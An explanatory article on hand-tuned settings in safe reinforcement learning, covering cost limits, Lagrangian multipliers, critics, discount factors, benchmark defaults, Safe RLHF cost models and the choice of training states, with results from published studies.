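# Hand-tuned design choices in safe reinforcement learning

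## What safe reinforcement learning leaves people to choose

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. After acting, the agent receives a score, the reward, and it gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures some harm that people care about. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. Researchers have published dozens of algorithms for this, and all of them leave the user to choose how much harm to allow, which situations the agent practises in, how large its neural networks are, how fast they change, and how much random behaviour to encourage. Practitioners call these choices hyperparameters. A poor choice can produce an agent that makes little progress on its task or does more harm than intended.

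### A robot among hazards

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small simulated robot on a flat floor, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The floor has a goal area with several hazards around it, which are circles that the robot can drive through but should not. When the robot reaches the goal, the goal moves and the hazards stay where they are. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the simulator shuffles the layout. Each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the episode's cost. Ray and colleagues allowed an average cost of 25 per episode, which is equivalent to spending one step in forty inside a hazard.

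In standard terms, this robot's state is what its sensors report at a given step, which includes its own motion and where the goal and hazards are relative to it. The action is a pair of numbers, one for each control. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. The robot gets a small reward for moving closer to the goal and a bonus for reaching it.

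Reward and cost conflict because the straight line to the goal often crosses a hazard. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the task in a faster simulator, with denser hazards and a cost that grows as the agent moves deeper into them. An agent trained without regard to cost averaged a return of 36.6 and a cost of 100.4, while one trained to a cost limit of 25 averaged 34.3 and 24.9. The limit removed about three quarters of the cost for a small loss of return, but on other tasks the loss is much larger.

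Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) A CMDP consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a cost function and a limit d. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and C(π) for its expected cost. The problem is to

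maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Ray and colleagues call the limit d "a human-selected hyperparameter". The constraint applies only to the average across episodes, so a single episode can go far over the limit. For example, nine episodes with no steps in hazards and one with 250 satisfy a limit of 25 exactly. Stricter versions cap the probability of a bad episode or the average of the worst ones, but most experiments use the plain average.

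Ray and colleagues object to replacing the limit with a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward for every unit of cost, because nobody can work out beforehand how much harm a given penalty will produce. The agent learns to drive through the hazards if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe. Results from Tomilin and colleagues support this objection. They fixed the penalty weight at 1 and trained on three versions of the robot task. The average cost was 10.2 on the easiest version and 87.5 on the hardest.

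### The Lagrangian loop

The usual remedy is to let the penalty move during training. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, describe such Lagrangian methods as dominant among algorithms that learn without building a model of their surroundings. They replace the constrained problem with a single quantity:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

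The bracket is the excess cost, the amount by which the policy overshoots the limit. The multiplier λ, which is never negative, turns that excess into a penalty on return. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Change the policy so as to raise return minus λ times cost. (The limit d is a constant, so it has no effect on this step.)
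3. Compare the average episode cost with the limit, and move λ accordingly.

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the manual of a popular code library, gives the rule for the last step as

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d)),

where η is a learning rate that somebody has to pick. Suppose that the robot begins with λ near zero. It soon learns to drive straight at the goal and runs up a cost of 60 per episode, an excess of 35. So λ rises, round after round, until a step in a hazard costs more than the detour would. The robot starts to go round, its cost drops below 25, λ shrinks, and cutting corners begins to pay again. With luck the two settle near the limit. The theory, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, summarise it, requires the policy to learn on a faster timescale than λ. In practice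 the cost often swings above and below the limit for a good while.

### Critics, old data and random actions

An episode contains a thousand actions, and the algorithm has to work out which of them contributed to the return and which to the cost. Actor-critic methods do this by training two networks alongside the policy, which is called the actor. A reward critic predicts the future reward from a given state, and a cost critic predicts the future cost. If the robot turns left and the outcome is better than the reward critic predicted, the difference, called the advantage, is positive, and the update makes that turn more probable in similar states. A Lagrangian method computes one advantage for reward and one for cost, and subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. The code in *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the manual for another library, SafePO, then divides the result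 by 1 + λ to keep a large multiplier from producing an enormous update. Errors in the cost critic directly affect behaviour, so the robot may drive into a hazard if the critic underestimates its cost.

Most of the actor-critic machinery in this field comes from two algorithms that use experience differently. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is on-policy. It gathers a batch with the current policy, makes several passes over it while limiting how far any action's probability can move (the "clip"), and discards it. SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy. It keeps past experience in a replay buffer and draws on it repeatedly. In the SAC runs of Tomilin and colleagues, the buffer held the latest million steps, and each step was used in training 16 times on average. Reuse is attractive when gathering experience causes harm, because an ordinary agent without a buffer must keep having accidents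 to learn from them, as Ray and colleagues point out. But old data comes from policies the agent no longer uses, and value estimates based on it can be biased. Tomilin and colleagues gave both families the same number of steps on four tasks and found neither better overall. On the robot task, SAC with a multiplier was overcautious, with a cost of 5.4 where 25 was allowed. PPO remains the usual base for Lagrangian methods, according to Spoor and colleagues.

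Both algorithms can reward randomness by adding α times the policy's entropy to the objective, where α is the entropy coefficient, or temperature. Entropy is high when many actions are about equally likely and low when one dominates. A larger α keeps the robot trying different turns and speeds for longer. In PPO, the bonus is usually a small extra term in the policy update, and some users set it to zero, as Spoor and colleagues did. In SAC, the bonus is part of the return, so the critics' value estimates include bonuses from later in the episode. SAC can also adjust α automatically. Rewarding randomness can be a problem near the edge of a hazard, where a small random change in the controls can send the robot into it.

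### What the algorithm learns and what a person sets

Training adjusts the weights of the policy and the critics, and the current value of λ. People choose nearly everything else. For PPO with a multiplier, the OmniSafe manual lists more than twenty options for the algorithm alone, and four more for the multiplier: the cost limit, the starting value of λ, its learning rate, and the method of updating it. So λ is only partly learned. Setting its starting value or learning rate high can keep reward low, and setting either one low can allow violations.

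Five groups of choices come up in nearly every project.

| Choice | Too low, too small or too narrow | Too high, too large or too hard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | Little progress; too little contact with hazards to learn where they end; low harm, if the agent can meet the limit at all | More progress and freer exploration, with the larger allowance spent inside hazards |
| Training states | Narrow: quick progress on familiar layouts, little exploration of others, harm when the layout changes | Hard from the start: slow progress, and exploration that consists mostly of violations |
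| Networks | Progress levels off; exploration repeats crude routes; the cost critic blurs the edges of hazards | Slower, less steady progress; critics fit accidents of the data, which misdirects exploration and hides hazards |
| Learning rates | Slow progress; exploration lingers on early habits; harm persists while λ catches up | Erratic progress; exploration can collapse onto one behaviour; cost swings around the limit |
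| Entropy coefficient | Exploration stops early, so the robot misses quicker or safer routes | Plenty of exploration, little precise progress, and random jolts into hazards |

These are tendencies, and some are better supported than others. The first row has direct evidence from the hazard arena. With the standard multiplier update, Spoor and colleagues obtained an average return of 22.8 under a limit of 25, and 6.6 under a limit of 10. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark of simulated piano playing, reports an exception to this row. Tight limits lowered one algorithm's return, as expected, but another algorithm, CUP, played worst under the loosest of four limits. That result comes from three runs that differ only in their random seeds.

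The lower rows need a different qualification. In a Lagrangian method, a bad learning rate may lower the return without changing the final cost, because the multiplier keeps pushing cost back towards the limit whatever the other settings are. Tomilin and colleagues found this by varying one setting at a time on a task where the robot pushes a block to the goal. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 took the return of PPO with a multiplier from 10.1 to 51.4, while cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1. The multiplier does not always keep cost near the limit. On a robot-arm task, the same algorithm with no entropy bonus finished with a cost of 32 and a very poor return. Still, someone who watched only the cost curve would miss most of the bad settings in that experiment.

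An entropy term can make a policy too random. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that SAC, which uses such a term, fails on some tasks with critical control requirements where PPO does better. On a hopping robot, however, the term helped by keeping the policy from settling on whatever looked best at the time.

### Harm during training and harm afterwards

In the table, "harm" covers both the harm the finished policy does in use and the total harm the agent does during training. Both count when a real robot learns in the physical world, but if all the training happens in a simulator, only the finished policy can hurt anyone.

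Ray and colleagues measure safety during training with the cost rate, the total cost of training divided by the total number of steps. For the hazard arena, a limit of 25 in 1,000 steps corresponds to a rate of 0.025. They trained the robot for ten million steps, so a run at exactly that rate would still include 250,000 steps inside hazards. The cost rate also doesn't show whether unsafe steps are consecutive or spread out. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths with similar total cost. On one, the agent spends eight consecutive steps in the forbidden zone, and on the other, never more than three. They regard the long stay as more harmful and also less useful, since short visits across the boundary help the critic learn where it is.

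Final scores are a poor guide to how well an algorithm kept to its safety limits during training. Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained algorithms on a task in which a simulated humanoid must run below a speed limit. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. Across the benchmark, P3O learned fastest of the four, and it broke the limit most on all but one of the tasks where any of them broke it.

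A single setting can therefore help on one count and hurt on the other. Latyshev and colleagues describe this dilemma for the cost limit, which must be loose enough for the agent to explore and tight enough to make the final policy safe. A tight limit from the start of training keeps the robot away from many hazards, but it may also leave the cost critic with too few examples to learn to recognise them. Entropy raises a similar problem, since random steering causes accidents in training and the finished robot need not steer randomly. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) trained SAC at several fixed temperatures, then removed the randomness by always taking the policy's most probable action. It disturbed that action at every step and counted how often the agent still kept the constraint. This tests only the finished policy, and a temperature that passes may have led to many accidents during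 training.

Tomilin and colleagues trained an agent without regard to cost for half of the training steps, then trained its networks with a safe algorithm for the other half. On a task where a two-legged walker has to step between hazards, this agent made better use of its cost allowance than one trained with the safe algorithm throughout, which had become too cautious. On the robot arm, most algorithms never brought cost back under the limit. Even where the method works, people seem unlikely to use it on a machine that can break things.

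### Benchmarks, libraries and inherited defaults

Most of these experiments use tasks that trace back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite containing the hazard arena and 17 other constrained tasks for three robots. Nobody maintains it any longer. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite on current software, added robots and tasks, and released SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. Their version of the hazard arena is called SafetyPointGoal1-v0. OpenAI's original code for the algorithms was also out of date, which was part of the reason the Peking University group behind *Safety-Gymnasium* built a larger library, *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). With OmniSafe, a newcomer can train PPO with a multiplier on the hazard arena in about four lines of code, without choosing any settings.

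Defaults matter because they are convenient to reuse, and the cost limit shows how one gets reused from paper to paper. Safety Gym specifies no limit, and Ray and colleagues wrote that the choice belongs to the human designer, but they used 25 in all their own experiments. SafePO has 25 in its example code, and Tomilin and colleagues adopted it for all eight of their tasks. *SGPC* (2026) still uses 25 as the default for every environment, whether the task is to avoid hazards or to stay below a speed limit, although it also tests 15 and 5.

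One limit is unlikely to suit such different tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that, with a uniform limit of 20, PPO with a multiplier kept a return of 23.5 on the hazard arena. On the block-pushing and button-pressing tasks, every method's return fell to almost nothing, so the methods could not be meaningfully compared.

Other settings pass from paper to paper in the same way, especially those for baselines, the older algorithms that researchers compare a new one against. *SB-TRPO* (2025) runs its baselines on "the official SafePO defaults", changing only the cost limit, which it sets to zero. For the new method, it does a small search over the one setting that had no established default. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) takes the settings for its on-policy baselines from OmniSafe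 and uses them in all experiments. Shared defaults make results comparable and save a great deal of computing, but they are not necessarily good. Ray and colleagues tuned theirs by hand to reach "reasonable performance", and cautioned that the results do not represent the best each class of algorithm can do.

A single inherited setting can change which algorithm scores higher. Tomilin and colleagues took their starting settings from Brax, a simulator whose defaults suit walking robots with no safety constraint. On the block-pushing task, PPO with a multiplier scored 25.3 with the inherited clip of 0.3, while FOCOPS, which has no clip, scored 50.3. When they lowered the clip to 0.1, PPO's return rose to 81.2 and overtook FOCOPS, while its cost stayed just under 25.

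## Setting the cost limit and the weight on safety

The hazard arena's customary cost limit of 25 may be generous or strict. It is generous if the robot could reach goals almost as quickly at a cost of 5, but strict if the robot can hardly reach a goal without a cost of 50, since it would then do very little under the limit. Finding out which is true requires training agents and measuring how much return they get at each level of cost.

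### Reading the frontier

Suppose someone trains many agents on the arena, each with a different balance between reward and cost, and plots their returns against their costs. The upper edge of the plot is the Pareto frontier, where return cannot rise without cost rising too. A cost limit selects a point on that frontier. The slope there, dR/dC, is the extra return gained per unit of additional allowed cost, so tightening the limit sacrifices a lot of return where the frontier is steep and almost none where it is flat.

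In the hazard arena, return rises steeply with cost at first and then flattens. When Spoor and colleagues loosened the limit from 10 to 25 under the standard multiplier update, return rose by about one unit for each extra step in a hazard. Two of their other runs on the arena had returns of 23.8 and 24.7 at costs of 25.5 and 30.8, a gain of about 0.17 units per step. The customary limit of 25 is therefore close to where the curve flattens. Lowering it to 10 loses most of the return, and raising it to 40 probably gains little.

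The multiplier λ has a simple relation to this slope. An agent trained with a fixed λ maximises R − λC. If it moves along the frontier by one unit of cost, it gains the slope in return and pays λ in penalty, so the move is worthwhile until the slope has fallen to λ. The agent therefore ends up where

dR/dC = λ.

A large λ gives a policy at the steep, low-cost end of the curve of reward against cost, and a small λ gives one further right. λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of cost, while the limit d sets how much cost is allowed. In theory, every limit has a matching weight, λ\*, that leads to the same policy, but nobody knows λ\* in advance.

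The policy also responds unevenly to changes in λ. At a corner of the curve where the slope drops from 3 to 0.1, any λ between those values produces the same policy. On a straight stretch, where the slope is constant, a tiny change in λ can move the agent from one end to the other. Someone tuning λ by hand may therefore see no effect for several attempts and then a very large one.

### What 2,480 training runs found

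In the March 2026 version of their study, Spoor and colleagues drew frontiers for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, the small point robot reaches goals, circles inside a boundary, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, a simulated hopper, walker, half-cheetah or ant must run fast without breaking a speed limit. For each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They ran each value with ten seeds, for 35 million steps per run.

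They then compared three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task. The first kept λ fixed at the value the sweep indicated for that limit, the second used the gradient update from the Lagrangian loop, and the third used a PID controller, which can also respond to the current size and trend of the excess cost. The whole study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours.

The frontiers differed in shape. On the circling task, return climbed steeply up to a cost of about 20 and hardly at all after that. The button task had a nearly constant slope. The hopper's frontier was steep below 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and steep again beyond 300. The best fixed λ varied just as much. At a limit of 25 it was 0.73 for pushing the box, 2.31 for the hazard arena and 4.33 for the buttons. Tightening the arena's limit to 10 doubled its best λ to 4.67. (These values come from code that rescales the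 gradients so that reward and cost pull equally hard at λ = 1. They shouldn't be copied into code that doesn't.)

No method was best in every case. The table shows the method with the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit, and the limits that Spoor and colleagues recommend for future tests.

| Task | Limits tested | Best at the tighter limit | Best at the looser limit | Recommended limits |
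|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 and 25 | Fixed | PID | 20, 150 |
| Goal (hazard arena) | 10 and 25 | Gradient | None complied | 15, 40 |
| Button | 10 and 25 | Gradient | PID | 50, 150 |
| Push | 10 and 25 | Gradient | PID | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | Gradient | PID | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker | 25 and 400 | Gradient | Gradient | 5, 400 |
| Half-cheetah | 25 and 400 | PID | Fixed | 5, 400 |
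| Ant | 25 and 400 | PID | Gradient | 5, 400 |

Such a comparison is easy to misread in the hazard arena, which the suite calls PointGoal1. At a limit of 10, the PID runs had an average return of 22.3 and the gradient runs only 6.6. But the PID runs had a cost of 27.5, nearly three times the limit, while the gradient runs stayed within it at 9.1. The PID result is almost the same as what the gradient update achieved under a limit of 25, so PID had reached a different point on the frontier rather than found a better way round the hazards.

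With the cost limit set at 25, all three methods exceeded it. The fixed and gradient multipliers both finished at a cost of 25.5, and PID finished at 30.8. Pass-or-fail scoring counts all three equally as failures, although going half a step per episode over the limit would hardly matter and going about six steps over might.

A loose limit can also permit more harm without raising the return. On the hopper, the gradient runs had a return of 1,683 under both limits, but their cost was 24.5 under the limit of 25 and 358 under the limit of 400.

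On the circling task with a limit of 25, the gradient runs had a mean cost of 19.9 over ten seeds and a standard deviation of 7.7, so some individual runs probably broke the limit even though the average met it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should therefore train to a stricter limit than the one they need. That seems sensible, and the spread between seeds suggests how large the margin should be. In the arena, where the gradient runs varied by only about half a unit, training to 23 should keep nearly every run under 25. The circling task would need a much larger margin. Measurement adds some error too because, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, people can only estimate an expected cost from a finite number of episodes.

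Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID configuration, with two very small gains and the trend term switched off. The small gains may be why PID missed the tight limit in the arena. Nearly all the runs used PPO. A preliminary check with SAC, on the circling task only and with five seeds, gave a frontier of a different shape and a worse trade-off. So a measured frontier depends on the algorithm as well as the task, and a better algorithm could move it. A steep slope means that the limit greatly reduces return on that task, not that the task is hard to learn.

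They mainly recommend testing every method at several limits, with at least one on a steep part of the frontier and one on a flat part. For the button task they suggest 50 and 150, both far above the usual 25. This fits the collapse that *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* found on that task under a uniform limit of 20. Few practitioners have the compute for 250 runs to draw one frontier. But running five values of λ with three seeds each would take about 345 core-hours at the study's rate, or roughly a day on a 16-core machine, and would show whether a proposed limit is near a steep part.

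### How far ahead the cost critic looks

The cost critic's forecasts of harm depend on another setting, the cost discount factor γ. The critic predicts

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …,

where c₀ is the cost now, c₁ the cost one step later, and so on. Since γ is below 1, later costs count for less. A common rule of thumb puts the critic's effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 2.5 steps for a discount of 0.6, about 3.3 for 0.7 and 100 for 0.99. A hazard ten steps away keeps 90% of its weight at 0.99, 3% at 0.7 and less than 1% at 0.6.

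Spoor and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 for both reward and cost. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, chose a much shorter horizon. They trained a critic to estimate the discounted probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over, and blocked any action whose estimate exceeded a threshold. By default, they set the discount to 0.7 and the threshold to 0.1. With these settings, an action that is certain to cause a failure six steps later scores 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and is blocked, while one that is certain to cause a failure seven steps later scores 0.08 and is allowed. A lower threshold would block actions that lead to more distant failures as well as less likely ones, so the two settings have to be chosen together. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both for each task, and used a discount of 0.65 in a task where the agent can cross a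 narrow bridge between two lava pits.

A short horizon worked well in the experiments. The agent fell into the lava in about 1% of training episodes, and a four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell in about 5%, a third of the rate for ordinary SAC. But a short horizon would work badly for a machine that cannot correct its course quickly. If a heavy robot needs ten steps to brake, a critic with a horizon of three will detect the hazard too late for the robot to stop.

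A long horizon, by contrast, makes it hard to tell actions apart. Over the next hundred steps, the arena robot will probably pass several hazards whether it turns left or right now. The critic's predictions for the two turns will therefore be close, and noise can easily hide the difference. An action's predicted risk also includes the risk from whatever the agent does afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues describe how this happens with old data, where a cautious action can look unsafe because an early, nearly random policy did something risky a few steps later. They dealt with it by training the critic on recent episodes in which the critic was already blocking dangerous actions.

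The discount can also change what the limit means. *CSPO* (2026) defines its constraint on the discounted sum of costs, whereas *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the plain sum. A robot that spends one step in forty inside hazards has a plain cost of 25 over 1,000 steps, but with a discount of 0.99 its discounted cost is only about 2.5. A discounted limit of 25 would let it spend a quarter of its time in hazards. The Lagrangian loop described earlier updates λ from the plain episode cost, so the discount affects only how costs are attributed to actions. Anyone who uses a limit from one paper in another's code should check that both use the same sum.

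### Replacing λ with another dial

Since λ is hard to set and its automatic updates are unreliable, some researchers have designed algorithms without it. *SB-TRPO* also drops the positive cost limit and aims for zero cost, because it is meant for cases where any violation is catastrophic. Lagrangian methods have particular trouble with a limit of zero. The excess cost can then never be negative, so λ can only rise, and the result depends heavily on the initial value of λ.

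The replacement is a number between 0 and 1 called the safety bias, β. The algorithm builds on TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that restricts how far the policy may move in one update. Each update has two steps:

1. Estimate the largest cost reduction available within the permitted move.
2. Choose the move that raises return the most while achieving at least a fraction β of that reduction.

With β = 1, every update reduces cost as much as possible, which reproduces an older algorithm called CPO. With β = 0.75, each update has some room to improve task performance. The paper proves that, in a finite problem with exact updates, any β strictly between 0 and 1 eventually leads to the lowest possible cost and the best return available at that cost, so in theory the choice of β within that range affects only how training gets there.

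In practice, β affects both. As it was raised from 0.6 to 0.9, the trained policies earned less reward but were more likely to complete an episode without a violation, and the trade-off was nearly linear. β still seems easier to set than λ. A value of 0.75 gave good results on all seven tasks in the main comparison, whereas the best fixed λ varied sixfold across four tasks in the study by Spoor and colleagues.

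The effect of a given β depends on the rest of the algorithm. The main experiments did not use a critic. With a critic added and β kept at 0.75, the share of violation-free episodes on a car version of the goal task fell from 66% to 40%. Raising β to 0.8 brought it back to 62%. A change of 0.05 therefore made a large difference in this case, although the paper describes the method as not overly sensitive to β.

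β also isn't measured in units of harm, so someone who can tolerate 25 steps in hazards can't express that limit with it, and the algorithm doesn't directly support positive limits. Even though the method aims for zero cost, it finished with an average cost of 18 on a harder version of the hazard arena and violated the constraint in about a third of episodes.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep the cost limit and the usual penalty for exceeding it, but also give the agent a small bonus for staying below it. A new hyperparameter sets the maximum bonus. If this is too large, the agent may avoid risk so thoroughly that it never reaches the goal. They used a maximum of 0.5 for running tasks, 0.1 for tasks like the hazard arena and 1.0 for a third suite, all with a cost limit of 25. On two running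 tasks, lowering the maximum from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the return but caused frequent violations.

This parameter doesn't look easier to set than λ, since it took a different value for each suite. The method also has a separate penalty weight, and the proof that the method solves the original problem requires that weight to be at least λ\*, which nobody knows beforehand.

### The same choice in language models

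Companies and researchers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model then learns to write replies that score well. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced, splits that judgement in two, with a reward model that scores how helpful a reply is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is. Training maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit d, normally with PPO and a multiplier. The prompt replaces the robot's state, and the reply replaces its action. Training also penalises the language model for drifting too far from the original model, with a weight that someone has to choose.

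In the arena, one unit of cost is a step inside a hazard. Here the cost is a score from a trained network, so a limit on it is only as reliable as the scores. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the scores are unreliable because the cost model learns mostly from comparisons. When it compares two harmless replies, it has to give one of them the higher cost. Five replies produce ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and lead the model to score a safe reply as unsafe. In one of their examples, a reply refused to help someone obtain government data and called the request dangerous and unethical. Safe RLHF's cost model scored the reply as unsafe, apparently because of those words. Tuning d or λ cannot correct these errors.

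Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on absolute labels instead, and replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess over the limit:

maximise R − λ max(0, C − d).

Their theorem guarantees an overshoot of at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the reward. When rewards run from 0 to R_max, for instance, a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε incurs a penalty greater than R_max, which is more than it could gain in reward. If R_max is 10 and the tolerable overshoot is 0.1, the theorem requires λ to be at least 100.

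This avoids part of Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties, because a large λ adds no penalty while the model stays under the limit. In their experiments, though, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ and do not calculate R_max. With λ at 10 in the same example, the theorem would allow an overshoot of 1. The constraint still applies to the average over prompts, so harmless replies to ordinary questions can offset harmful replies to rare, hostile ones.

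Other successors alter different parts of the problem:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF offers no formal assurance that the trained model will meet its limit. It requires the model to meet the limit with high probability, which means that someone must also decide how high.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the multiplier loop to models that handle images as well as text. It tracks cost with a moving average and divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, much as SafePO does for robots.
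- *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a ceiling on the multiplier. Once λ reaches the ceiling, it works like an ordinary fixed penalty, and a ceiling that is too low can leave the limit unenforced.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and makes the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is generating its reply.

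All of these still require someone to decide how much harm is acceptable. That is harder here than in the arena because few people know intuitively what an average harmfulness score of 0.1 would mean for a model's users.

### How much harm is tolerable

Setting a cost limit involves both a value judgement and engineering, and research practice tends to mix the two. Tomilin and colleagues describe the limit in their benchmark as a way to adjust task difficulty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* assigns looser limits to harder tasks to keep the scores informative. Both are reasonable ways to design a benchmark, but loosening the limit for harder tasks would be perverse for a machine that works near people, because a harder driving task does not make hitting a pedestrian more acceptable.

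*SB-TRPO* similarly argues that a positive limit confuses the problem statement with a tuning setting, because the amount of violation an algorithm needs in order to learn varies by task. It reports about 17 per episode on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on running tasks. In the paper's test on a swimming task, raising CPO's limit from 0 to 15 cut the share of violation-free episodes from 99% to about 0.1% without substantially improving the reward.

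The complaint about the confusion is valid, but a limit of zero doesn't suit every problem. The paper accepts that some costs, such as wear or battery use, are tolerable in moderation. And when an algorithm is trained toward a cost of zero but ends up at 18, somebody still has to decide whether 18 is low enough for the algorithm to be used.

The value judgement begins with deciding what to count as a cost, before anyone picks a limit. Eckel and colleagues object that the usual constraint treats rare, severe events as equal to frequent, mild ones. Whoever writes the cost function decides how many scrapes are as bad as one crash. For language models, people make the same kind of decision when they label the data. Pandit and colleagues mark any reply that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent purpose, so a cost model trained on those labels will restrict a locksmith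 as much as a burglar.

In the lava task from Srinivasan and colleagues, the agent's route depended directly on the tolerated risk. With an allowed failure probability of 0.05, the agent took the long way round the pits, and at 0.2 it went straight between them. Either route can be reasonable, depending on how bad a fall is compared with a delay. Yet for their main experiments, the researchers tuned this threshold and the discount for the best performance in pre-training. That is acceptable in a simulation, but it means the allowed level of danger is chosen for ease of training.

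It would be better to decide first how much harm is tolerable, in terms that the people exposed to it can understand, such as collisions per thousand hours. Engineers can then convert that figure into a cost limit, subtract a margin for variation between runs, and choose the discount and the method of updating λ. They also need to check whether the algorithm can meet the limit. In *OmniPiano*, both algorithms tested still exceeded the strictest of the four limits after five million steps.

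The frontier is useful to both groups. If the tolerable level is on a flat stretch, there is a good case for a tighter limit because it would reduce performance only a little. If it is on a steep stretch, the people responsible can see how much performance they are giving up for safety and may decide to pay for better sensors or more training. They may also reconsider how much harm to accept, but the people exposed to it should have a say. If the robot can't do its job within the agreed limit, it isn't ready for use.

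## Choosing which states the agent trains on

A cost limit of 25 applies to an average over episodes, so what it permits depends on which episodes go into the average. The critics depend on the same choice, because they learn most about the states that turn up most often in their data. How often each state appears in the data behind these updates is the training-state distribution. Nobody sets it with a single number. It comes out of four decisions, usually in different parts of the code:

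- where each episode starts
- whether the simulator can reset the agent to any state or only to its usual starting point
- what the replay buffer keeps, and how the algorithm samples from it
- which experience the algorithm uses to estimate the cost when it updates λ

The policy also affects the distribution, since it determines where the agent goes after the start.

### Where episodes start

Suppose that 90% of the arena's random layouts are easy, and a trained robot has a cost of 10 on them. In the other 10% it begins in a cluster of hazards and has a cost of 160. The average cost is

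0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 160 = 25.

The policy meets the limit, so λ does not change, even though the cost from a hard start is more than six times the limit. If the robot is then deployed where easy and hard starts are equally common, its average cost rises to 85, although its behaviour is the same.

Training on more hard starts gives the critics enough data to learn from, but it also raises the measured cost. With equal shares of easy and hard starts, that cost is 85, and λ rises until the robot is too cautious on the easy starts. One way to correct this is to weight each episode in the cost estimate by its start type's expected share in use, divided by that type's share in training. Easy episodes get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and hard ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which brings the estimate back to 25. The weighted average still hides the cost of 160 on hard starts. If that cost is unacceptable wherever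 it occurs, the hard starts need their own limit and multiplier.

Varied starts also seem to make the limit harder to meet. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on three navigation tasks built with Safety Gym. In one the hazard and the goal never moved, in another only the goal moved between episodes, and in the third everything did. CPO and SAC with a multiplier both learned to stay within the limit on the first two tasks but failed on the third. The tasks also had different numbers of hazards and different cost limits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layout. Still, an agent that always meets the same hazards can memorize one safe route, so a good safety score on a fixed layout may reflect only that memorized route.

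### Which costs move the multiplier

Off-policy algorithms have another way to get the cost wrong. Suppose half of the replay buffer comes from an old policy that cost 60 per episode and half from the current one, which costs 20. An even sample gives an estimate of

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40.

So λ rises as if the robot were 15 over the limit, when it is actually 5 under. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the old policy had a cost of 10 and the current one has a cost of 36, the estimate is 23, and λ falls while the robot is over the limit. On-policy methods such as PPO avoid both errors.

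*Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem with Safe SLAC, an off-policy method for robots that see only a small camera image. Earlier work had updated λ using the cost critic's predictions, averaged over states from the replay buffer. When Hogewind and colleagues tried this, the predictions were so biased that the agent could not learn a safe policy, and standard corrections for biased critics didn't help. They attributed the bias to the camera's limited view, the off-policy data and the critic's learning from its own next-step predictions. They didn't test these causes separately, so stale data may be only part of the explanation.

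Hogewind and colleagues fixed this by updating λ from the real, undiscounted cost of each new training episode, while still training the networks on the buffer. With a cost limit of 25, the method then found safe policies on nearly all of the six Safety Gym tasks. Fresh episodes remove the bias but add noise, since one episode's cost can be far from the average. The update was stable only when λ changed slowly enough, so the designer has to choose how many episodes to average or how slowly λ should change.

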